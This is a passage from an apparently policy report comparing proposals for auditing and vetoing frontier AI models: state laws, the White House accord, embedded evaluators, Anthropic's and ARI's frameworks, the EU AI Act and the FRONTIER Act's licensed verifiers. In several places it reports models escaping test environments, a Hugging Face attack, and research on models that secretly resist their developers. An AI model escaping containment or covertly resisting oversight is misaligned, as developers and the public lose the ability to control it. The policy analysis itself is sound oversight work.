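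OpenAI's blueprint also leaves important terms undefined, including "severe risk," which determines what companies must test for, which employees the law protects when they raise concerns, and when a developer is liable. Khan compares "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. There is also no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model.

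OpenAI can fairly reply that it wrote a set of principles, not a bill. Congress could borrow many definitions from state laws, and Khan herself notes that SB 53 already has its own. The missing measurements are arguably a reason to prefer this view to a stricter one, because a vague test can still produce a useful report, but using it to ban a product would be much harder to justify.

That reply is less convincing on who designs the measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with frontier developers, using data the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the test for recursive self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts check them, and make the final decisions itself.

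The third objection is that companies could be freed from state rules before the federal ones work. Congress could cancel state laws in a day, whereas CAISI might need years to develop tests and certify assessors. SB 53 is already in force, so if preemption came first, people in California would lose protections they have now.

OpenAI's text partly answers this, because it calls for preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But a framework can be in place on paper before anyone can carry it out. Congress could remove the ambiguity by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating. Developers would have to follow two sets of rules for a while, but the extra cost should be modest, since OpenAI says the state laws already have much in common.

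Careful timing would not settle the whole dispute over preemption. Mowshowitz would seriously consider a deal like OpenAI's, but he has five worries about it:

1. The penalties might be too small to force a company to comply.
2. The federal government might not enforce the law, or might enforce it only against companies it dislikes.
3. Congress might weaken state laws that were already compromises.
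4. If preemption covered every frontier risk, states could not fill the gaps, and Congress might never return to the subject.
5. Politicians might decide that they had solved the problem.

Recent events give the second worry some support. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Under one national law, a president who preferred self-policing could leave the whole country without enforcement, whereas California's attorney general could still act if there were state laws.

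Khan also questions whether this system needs private assessors. The US government uses them to check the security of cloud computing services, partly because there are too many services for officials to check. But there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, which might be quicker to set up and would avoid having developers pay their own assessors. OpenAI prefers several sources of expertise to a single gatekeeper, and private assessors might become more necessary as the number of models grows.

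### What the state laws require

OpenAI bases its federal plan on three state laws. All three make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but only Illinois requires an outside audit.

| Law | Key date | Main duties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | No |
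| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework and update it yearly; report on new or modified models before release | Yes, every year |

Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation, make sure it receives reports of enough serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can do AI research by itself. The state also has to decide how detailed a company's safety framework must be, which will affect how much anyone can learn from checking it.

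New York's RAISE Act is similar. The legal publisher Mondaq reported the Act's starting date in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois goes further. The Transparency Coalition reports that SB 315 sets rules on what auditors can see, how long audit records must be kept, and what becomes public. The developer's safety framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance, and how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, so auditors will have a list of subjects to examine. No developer has yet had to undergo one of these audits, so there is no evidence of how well they work.

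The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, a $1 million fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Mowshowitz thinks million-dollar fines are far too low and doubts that even billion-dollar fines would be enough on their own.

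A company that breaks its published promises may face more than these fines. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that OpenAI endangered and misled the public, and CBS News reports that it accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's unfair competition law. OpenAI had assured people that it tested its models under strict controls, and the attorney general says it ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims yet. But the case shows how a public statement about safety can later become evidence, which gives companies a reason to make their disclosures accurate, though it might also encourage them to promise less.

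### The promises of September 2026

While those laws were taking shape, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

On 29 September, Amodei and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, each company should have four layers of control:

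1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company responds.

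The layers are meant to catch one another's mistakes. If the monitoring system failed to detect a model trying to reach the internet, for example, the internal team might find the fault. If the team missed it or kept quiet, the outside auditor could tell the board.

But the accord has few details. The National Law Review notes that it does not specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test the controls, or what a board committee must do about a serious problem. The accord also falls well short of "audit and publish" because it does not require anyone to publish an audit report. The public might learn only that a company had hired an auditor and was satisfied with the result.

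Anthropic was the first to act on the pledges. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, the company said it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

The METR team has six members, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks that is too few. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with Anthropic's documents. Six people could still thoroughly investigate one or two questions, such as whether Anthropic would notice a model trying to escape its controls, but they probably could not audit the whole company.

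OpenAI's own programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower than Altman's pledge. It consists of several separate projects, including Apollo's work on models that might secretly resist their developer. According to ITPro, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will study models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish what it finds. Depending on the project, assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

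This is much deeper access than an ordinary customer has, but critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say it is less than an employee would have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

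OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the programme may well satisfy the accord but does not meet Altman's earlier, stronger promise. The difference matters because an assessor who can speak only to approved staff may never hear from the person who knows what went wrong.

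Some employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak up. That fear could make interviews less useful even if OpenAI was right about the dismissals.

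On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for the rest of the accord. Besides hiring auditors by the end of the year, companies should announce by then how they will put internal controls in place. CNA reports that minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "aim to" have held their first board committee reviews. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to compare a company with.

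### Why OpenAI changed its position

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the bill's author that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, and that the bill would slow innovation and push talented people out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

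Less than two years later, OpenAI (2026), in its public policy agenda, supported all three state laws described above. Its blueprint called for annual audits under federal law. In the same week, the company agreed to let the government review its models before release under a voluntary order from President Trump, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. In September, it urged Congress to make national safety rules mandatory, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

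This is a real but partial reversal. SB 1047 would have required audits and also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI's blueprint still doesn't include such a ban. Anthropic, by contrast, proposed eight days later that government should be able to block a release.

New evidence about risk could explain part of the change. OpenAI's blueprint refers to AI systems becoming more useful for cyberattacks and biological misuse, and to early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Those concerns were much more speculative in 2024. The Hugging Face attack happened a month after the blueprint came out, so it cannot explain the blueprint, but it may have made the company's September appeal more urgent.

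OpenAI also wanted federal rules throughout this period, which gave it a reason to oppose a state bill in 2024 and to support a federal bill in 2026 that would replace state laws. The company had more to gain from a national law once several states were regulating frontier models, because it might otherwise face a different audit in each one. But preemption cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill, which would impose audits even if Congress did nothing.

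A less flattering explanation is that expensive rules would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Khan compares the audit and the evaluation before release to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach as it became a frontier developer. The effect on start-ups would depend on where Congress set the threshold and who paid, and OpenAI specifies neither. If the threshold resembled California's, which is $500 million in revenue, the audit fee alone would not be much of a barrier. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit would cost at most $600,000, or 0.12% of that revenue.

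The ban on federal use of untested models could matter more. Khan warns that if CAISI had time to evaluate only a few companies, agencies might have to buy from a short list of established ones. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller developers were already unhappy about the unpublished rules for the government's review of frontier models, after officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies. This suggests that testing can favour large companies, but it does not show that OpenAI changed its position for that reason.

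OpenAI's lobbying should provide better evidence of its motives. If Congress considered a bill with mandatory audits but no preemption, the company's response would show how much it wanted the audits themselves. Mowshowitz also wants to see whether the political action committees that OpenAI supports take the position set out in the blueprint.

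## Second view: test independently and let government stop a release

Under the first view, the developer in the earlier example could ignore a public institute's advice and release its model to everyone. Supporters of the second view would keep the tests and published reports, but also give government the legal power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model that is too dangerous.

### The case for a veto

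Some harms cannot be undone. If a model helps someone make and release a contagious virus, courts can award damages years later, but nobody can take the virus back. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. To prevent the harm in either case, government has to act before the model is released.

A published warning may also not help the people most at risk. The hospital patients in the example had never bought anything from the developer, and reading the institute's report in April would not have protected them in June.

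A developer that heeds a warning may also lose business to one that doesn't. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model because of cybersecurity risks, but another company could have chosen differently. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to a system in which public safety depends on which chief executive is in charge. A government veto would apply to every frontier developer, so a company would be less likely to lose business by being careful.

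An American airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes similar treatment for frontier models. They would have to undergo technical tests and audits, and government would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards.

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

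The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, gives the details. Its first part covers testing and enforcement, and its second covers society's resilience, which this report discusses under the fifth view.

The rules would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who each year either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial test would exempt most small companies. Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results for each significantly riskier model they release, as well as a report on their overall risks every six months.

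An independent evaluator would then read the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and question the company. The evaluator would publish a review covering whether the report was informative enough and soundly reasoned, whether the company had good reasons for its redactions, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the main conclusions. Evaluators would generally be free to publish what they liked, except confidential information. METR had less freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report earlier in 2026, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

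Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a model, and offers "possible approaches" instead of a single recommendation. In the main one, a government agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

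The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Separate civil penalties for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global revenue, though Anthropic does not suggest a percentage.

The framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft implies, because it does not require an evaluator to approve or even review each new model before release. In the example, the developer could publish its own test results in April and release the model the same day. If the evaluator's next review was due in July, it would come a month after the attack on the hospitals. To get something like aircraft certification, legislators would have to require an outside review before a developer releases any model much more capable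 than its last one.

In the fourth situation, much also depends on the evaluator's judgement. Anthropic suggests, as a safeguard, that the agency should not act on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could then step in when an evaluator called the risk "significant" but not when the evaluator called it "moderate", and the developer would normally choose the evaluator. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and proposes that government rate evaluators and perhaps assign highly rated ones at random when the stakes are high.

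### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic already supported outside testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It expected the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing before companies could deploy models widely. But it wanted a "minimal viable policy" with a small set of compulsory tests. Companies would first run a quick automated test, and experts would examine a model more thoroughly only if that test found a possible problem. Private firms, universities and governments would share the work, with governments concentrating on national security.

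Anthropic's 2026 framework proposes stronger government powers than its 2024 post, which did not propose an agency that could block a release. But the framework covers a narrower set of risks, leaving out harms the post included, such as discrimination and threats to elections.

Amodei says the evidence changed. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required disclosure. Mythos Preview later found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals. Amodei thinks that biological risks may follow soon and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come not long after.

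Anthropic also has commercial interests here. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. The company had filed a draft for a stock market listing earlier that month and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, in the same week as the essay, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out. The financial threshold partly answers the charge about dominance, since it would exempt most start-ups. The rules would also bind Anthropic, and following them would not protect it from lawsuits.

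### Where the aviation comparison holds and where it fails

Frontier models, like airliners, come from a few large companies, their safety is hard for the public to judge, and a serious failure could kill many people. The FAA can ground aircraft it has already certified, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Certification had not revealed the fault, so the case supports having the power to withdraw a product as well as to approve it.

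The comparison with aviation is less helpful on what a regulator should test for. Aviation engineers have spent decades working out how strong a wing must be and how to measure its strength. For frontier models, there is no agreed level of safety and often no reliable test. An FAA for AI would have to invent many of its standards while making decisions based on them.

An aircraft's design also stays much the same after certification, but AI developers constantly change their models and safeguards. Shortly before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that model weights may one day change every hour and differ for each user. He would therefore regulate the company more than the individual model.

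AI models also differ from aircraft in that many of their users will deliberately try to defeat their safeguards. A regulator who finds a model safe in ordinary use has learned little about what a determined criminal could do with it. A model can also do damage before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, while an aircraft that is still being designed poses no danger to the public.

Amodei writes that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, and would then need stricter controls than he now proposes.

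Anthropic's draft may be closer to how the United States regulates cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. This works well enough when a defect shows up in a few accidents before it causes many. A similar system for AI would be a poor defence against a model whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

### What the European Union already has

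Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its global revenue or €15 million. Under the 3% limit, a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with at most $1 million for each violation of California's SB 53.

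The requirement for outside testing comes mainly from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, the Act's term for the most serious and widespread dangers. The evaluators should get deep access to each model, including its internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

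A developer need not use outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The first exception makes sense for minor updates, though many small changes could add up to a large one. The second could matter more, because there are few qualified evaluators and the duty disappears when they are all busy. Developers can also decline to sign the Code and show in another way that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

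So far the Commission has used its new powers only to request information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August, some of them about safety, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. If the answers are not good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

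On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that developers did not always know what their AI agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that formal investigations were possible. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used these powers to evaluate a model itself, restrict one or fine a developer.

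The Act may not cover such incidents at all. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and experts doubted that it applied to the Hugging Face attack, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. If the experts are right, Europe's power to restrict models begins too late for some of the dangers it was meant to address.

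The Commission may also have too few people to use its powers often. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 staff when those powers took effect.

### Should government do the testing itself?

Anthropic would start with private evaluators but thinks a government agency could eventually supplement or replace them. Khan pointed out that government staff could assess frontier developers without private help because there are so few of them. Officials could also use classified weapons information that private testers are not allowed to see.

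Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-2 audits of five developers would cost at least $5 million a year. That is a small sum for the federal government, but it is half the current budget of CAISI, which would probably do the work.

CAISI is not equipped to do this work now. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). In April, officials hired a director and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months. In November the centre, now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head.

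Ball doubts that any government agency could do this work well. An agency would need outstanding technical experts, who could earn far more in industry, and large amounts of computing power at short notice. Rules on government pay and purchasing make both hard to get. A government can choose to spend more, as Britain does, but money alone would not remove those rules. Congress could write exemptions into the law or put the testers in a national laboratory that is already exempt.

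CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Hatheway worries about its closeness to industry, because it relies on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as their main point of contact in government. A more recent concern is its closeness to the president. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. ABC News reports that some people expect the move to give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings.

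CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot tell whether that has happened. Government testing would avoid one conflict of interest, because developers would no longer pay their own examiners. But it could create another if the president could dismiss the examiners or keep their results secret. A law that gave this testing to CAISI would therefore need to guarantee its funding, protect its director from dismissal without good reason, and require it to publish at least a summary of every evaluation.

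### Adding minimum standards

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a more demanding plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It proposes a federal law under which government would examine developers from the start and set the minimum standards that their safety frameworks must meet.

ARI distinguishes two kinds of audit: compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and adequacy assurance, which checks whether that framework is good enough. A developer might promise to test its models for cyber risks but set no limit on how dangerous a model it will release. It could run the tests, find that a model can break into hospital computer systems, release it anyway, and still pass a compliance check. It would fail an adequacy check if the federal standard required a limit.

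Private verifiers might one day help with compliance, but only government could judge adequacy. Officials would update the standards regularly and could tighten them when one developer showed that better protection was possible. They could change the technical requirements as knowledge improved, but could not lower the margin of safety. One group of officials would test models, and another would continuously supervise each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

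| | Anthropic's framework | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 10^25 training operations, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | At least 10^26 training operations, plus at least $100 million a year spent on training |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated research | Similar, plus chemical, nuclear and other weapons, and large-scale manipulation |
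| Who examines the developer | An independent evaluator, possibly government later | Government, possibly with private verifiers later |
| What the examiner compares it with | No fixed minimum for safety | Federal minimum standards |
| How government can stop a model | Several options, including a lawsuit by an agency | The developer's own stopping rules, penalties, and emergency orders |
| Use inside the company | In risk reports, where relevant | Covered in the same way as public release |

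ARI's approach addresses two of the weaknesses in Anthropic's. Officials would apply a published standard, so less would depend on an evaluator's wording. The rules would also cover models that only the developer's staff use, and the emergency power could stop a model during development.

But the blueprint depends heavily on government being competent. Setting good minimum standards requires good science, and the federal body with the most relevant expertise has $10 million and no permanent director. ARI would give the examiners dedicated funding and special hiring powers, which Congress would have to approve. Until then, Anthropic's plan would be easier to start because it relies on existing evaluators.

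### Delay, political misuse and foreign rivals

The United States already has some experience with an informal veto. Ball writes that after President Trump signed an order in June for voluntary testing, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. In August, ARI wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified grounds.

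According to Ball, each week of delay is expensive because developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Delay can also make people less safe. Hospitals could use the model in the example to find and repair flaws in their own software, and developers learn how to improve safeguards by watching how people use a model.

Both proposals include ways to keep any interruption short. Anthropic suggests fast-track lawsuits, or temporary orders that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. ARI's emergency orders would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court for an extension, and they would also lapse if the court took too long to rule. But if officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants development or deployment to stop until they settle the matter, and it sets no deadline for that.

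An agency could use its veto to delay a model's general release rather than ban it. Hospitals and software companies could use the model for a few weeks before everyone else, which would give them a head start on defense. Ball worries that such arrangements might become permanent and leave only governments and large companies with access to the most powerful AI. A fixed end date, which officials could extend only with new evidence, would reduce that risk.

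Political misuse is harder to prevent. A president could use safety as a pretext to punish a company that criticised him or to help one that supported him. Anthropic's safeguards would limit the agency to a list of specific violations, require it to treat models of similar capability alike, and let developers appeal quickly to a court. Its draft bill would leave the decision to halt a model to a federal judge. ARI would let only senior officials named in the law issue emergency orders, and a court could uphold an order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

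These safeguards would clearly improve on the informal veto, under which a company may not even know what it is accused of. But the White House could still pressure companies by telephone after Congress created a formal procedure, unless the law also barred officials from restricting models in any other way. Judges may also be reluctant to overrule the government on a technical question of national security.

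Foreign competition limits what a veto can achieve. A country can make foreign developers obey its rules if they want to sell there, as the EU does, but it cannot stop them from releasing a model elsewhere. If an American agency blocked a model and a Chinese company published the weights of a similar one six months later, the block would have delayed the release of such a model by six months. That could be enough time to repair the most important software, but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat.

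Ball argues that restricting sales also threatens the investment behind America's lead, because companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. Anthropic and ARI respond mainly by limiting their proposed rules to a few wealthy developers and the gravest risks. ARI's law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. In 2024 Anthropic suggested that countries could agree to recognise one another's tests, which would spare developers from repeating them in every market. Such agreements would be easiest to reach among allies, and would do least about the rivals that concern opponents of a veto.

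## Third view: license private verifiers and let them compete

ARI's plan for a government veto needs officials expert enough to write and apply detailed safety standards. Anthropic's plan relies on outside evaluators but gives them no fixed standard. Supporters of the third view want government to decide how safe frontier models must be and leave the checking to competing, licensed independent verification organizations. Government could revoke the licences of organizations that did poor work.

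Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They proposed that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a similar model to American legislators.

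### How the market would work

The government would first choose an outcome. For the model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, it might require the developer to keep the risk of a very large cyberattack acceptably low. The government would not specify which filter to install or how many test questions to ask.

It would then license organisations that could show they were able to check for that outcome. One applicant might plan to pay professional hackers to attack the model's safeguards, while another might plan to build copies of hospital networks and watch what the model does inside them. Both could get a licence, and both could improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

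Suppose the verifier that uses hackers approves the model in March, and in June a criminal gang uses the model to attack two hundred hospitals. Officials would ask whether a competent verifier should have found the problem. If they decided that it should have, they could revoke the verifier's licence, and its other customers would have to find a new verifier.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. In its statement on a federal bill, Fathom (2026) says that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods because they could lose their licences if their work did not hold up in practice.

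Competition could also make the checks worse. Developers choose their verifier, and many would prefer one that is cheap, quick and lenient. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. The market would reward good work only if lenient verifiers lost their licences.

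Catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are lenient. If each model a careless verifier approved had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a two-in-three chance of no catastrophes after 20 approvals. Officials would have to look for earlier signs, such as near misses, or repeat some of the tests themselves. They would need fewer experts than an agency that did all the testing, but enough to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

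Hadfield and Clark would require developers by law to take part. Fathom originally backed SB 813, a California bill for a voluntary scheme. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. Fathom now supports a federal bill that would make verification compulsory for the largest developers and give them no protection from lawsuits.

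### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

That bill is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and gives larger companies more duties.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
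| Frontier | No minimum | Report on new models; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish a safety framework and follow it | Yearly audit of whether the company follows its framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also answer the verifier's findings | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

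Only very large developers would need a licensed verifier. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the requirement to a smaller company that trained an unusually dangerous model.

### The standard and the licence

The verifier must judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Its thresholds for deaths and damage are the same as those in Anthropic's draft, but it also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft that a model commits without human oversight.

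This standard may be weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of enabling an attack that would cost $500 billion. The expected loss would be $5 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass, even if the developer could have halved the risk with a $50 million safeguard. Congress could fix this by also requiring developers to adopt any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Verifiers would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which AI auditors do not normally do, and a developer could look for a verifier with optimistic estimates.

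To get a licence, an applicant would give the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff, how it would check that developers fixed problems, and how it would keep up with new technology. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on particular risks.

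The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier misled the department, strayed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, even if they had caused no harm. It could keep its licence in that case if it showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, though some might protect themselves by listing every weakness they could think of.

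The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would risk a claim for billions of dollars over a job that might pay $1 million. But a merely careless verifier would have little to fear from the courts, so deterring carelessness would depend almost entirely on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

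### What happens after a bad report

A verifier would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information undermined an earlier finding. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The assessment would include models that only the developer's staff use.

If the verifier recommended repairs, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send its response and the verifier's opinion to the department, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that refused access or missed one of these steps could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

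The bill is much less clear about a developer that follows the procedure but doesn't make the repairs. It requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but its list of penalties doesn't include failing to make a repair.

In the hospital example, the verifier might report in March that the model's safeguards were too weak. The developer could promise to improve them by August, and the verifier could reply that August was too late. The developer could still release the model in April, with the government fully informed, and the gang could attack in June. Fathom has asked for more government powers to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Until Congress adds them, the bill would treat most bad reports much as the first view does, requiring the developer to respond but letting it release the model anyway.

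### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, as in Anthropic's draft bill. But the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use without first asking a judge.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the order during that time. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. A court in Washington could overturn it. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

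The Secretary could use this power broadly, because the bill defines an imminent risk as any catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". That definition could have covered the hospital example, but it could also let officials stop a model on weak evidence, and the developer might have to wait weeks for a judge.

The bill does address a weakness of the veto plans, under which the White House could keep pressuring companies informally. It would forbid all federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except as the bill allows, and companies could sue if officials tried. They might still get around this by giving a different reason.

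### The bill after the elections

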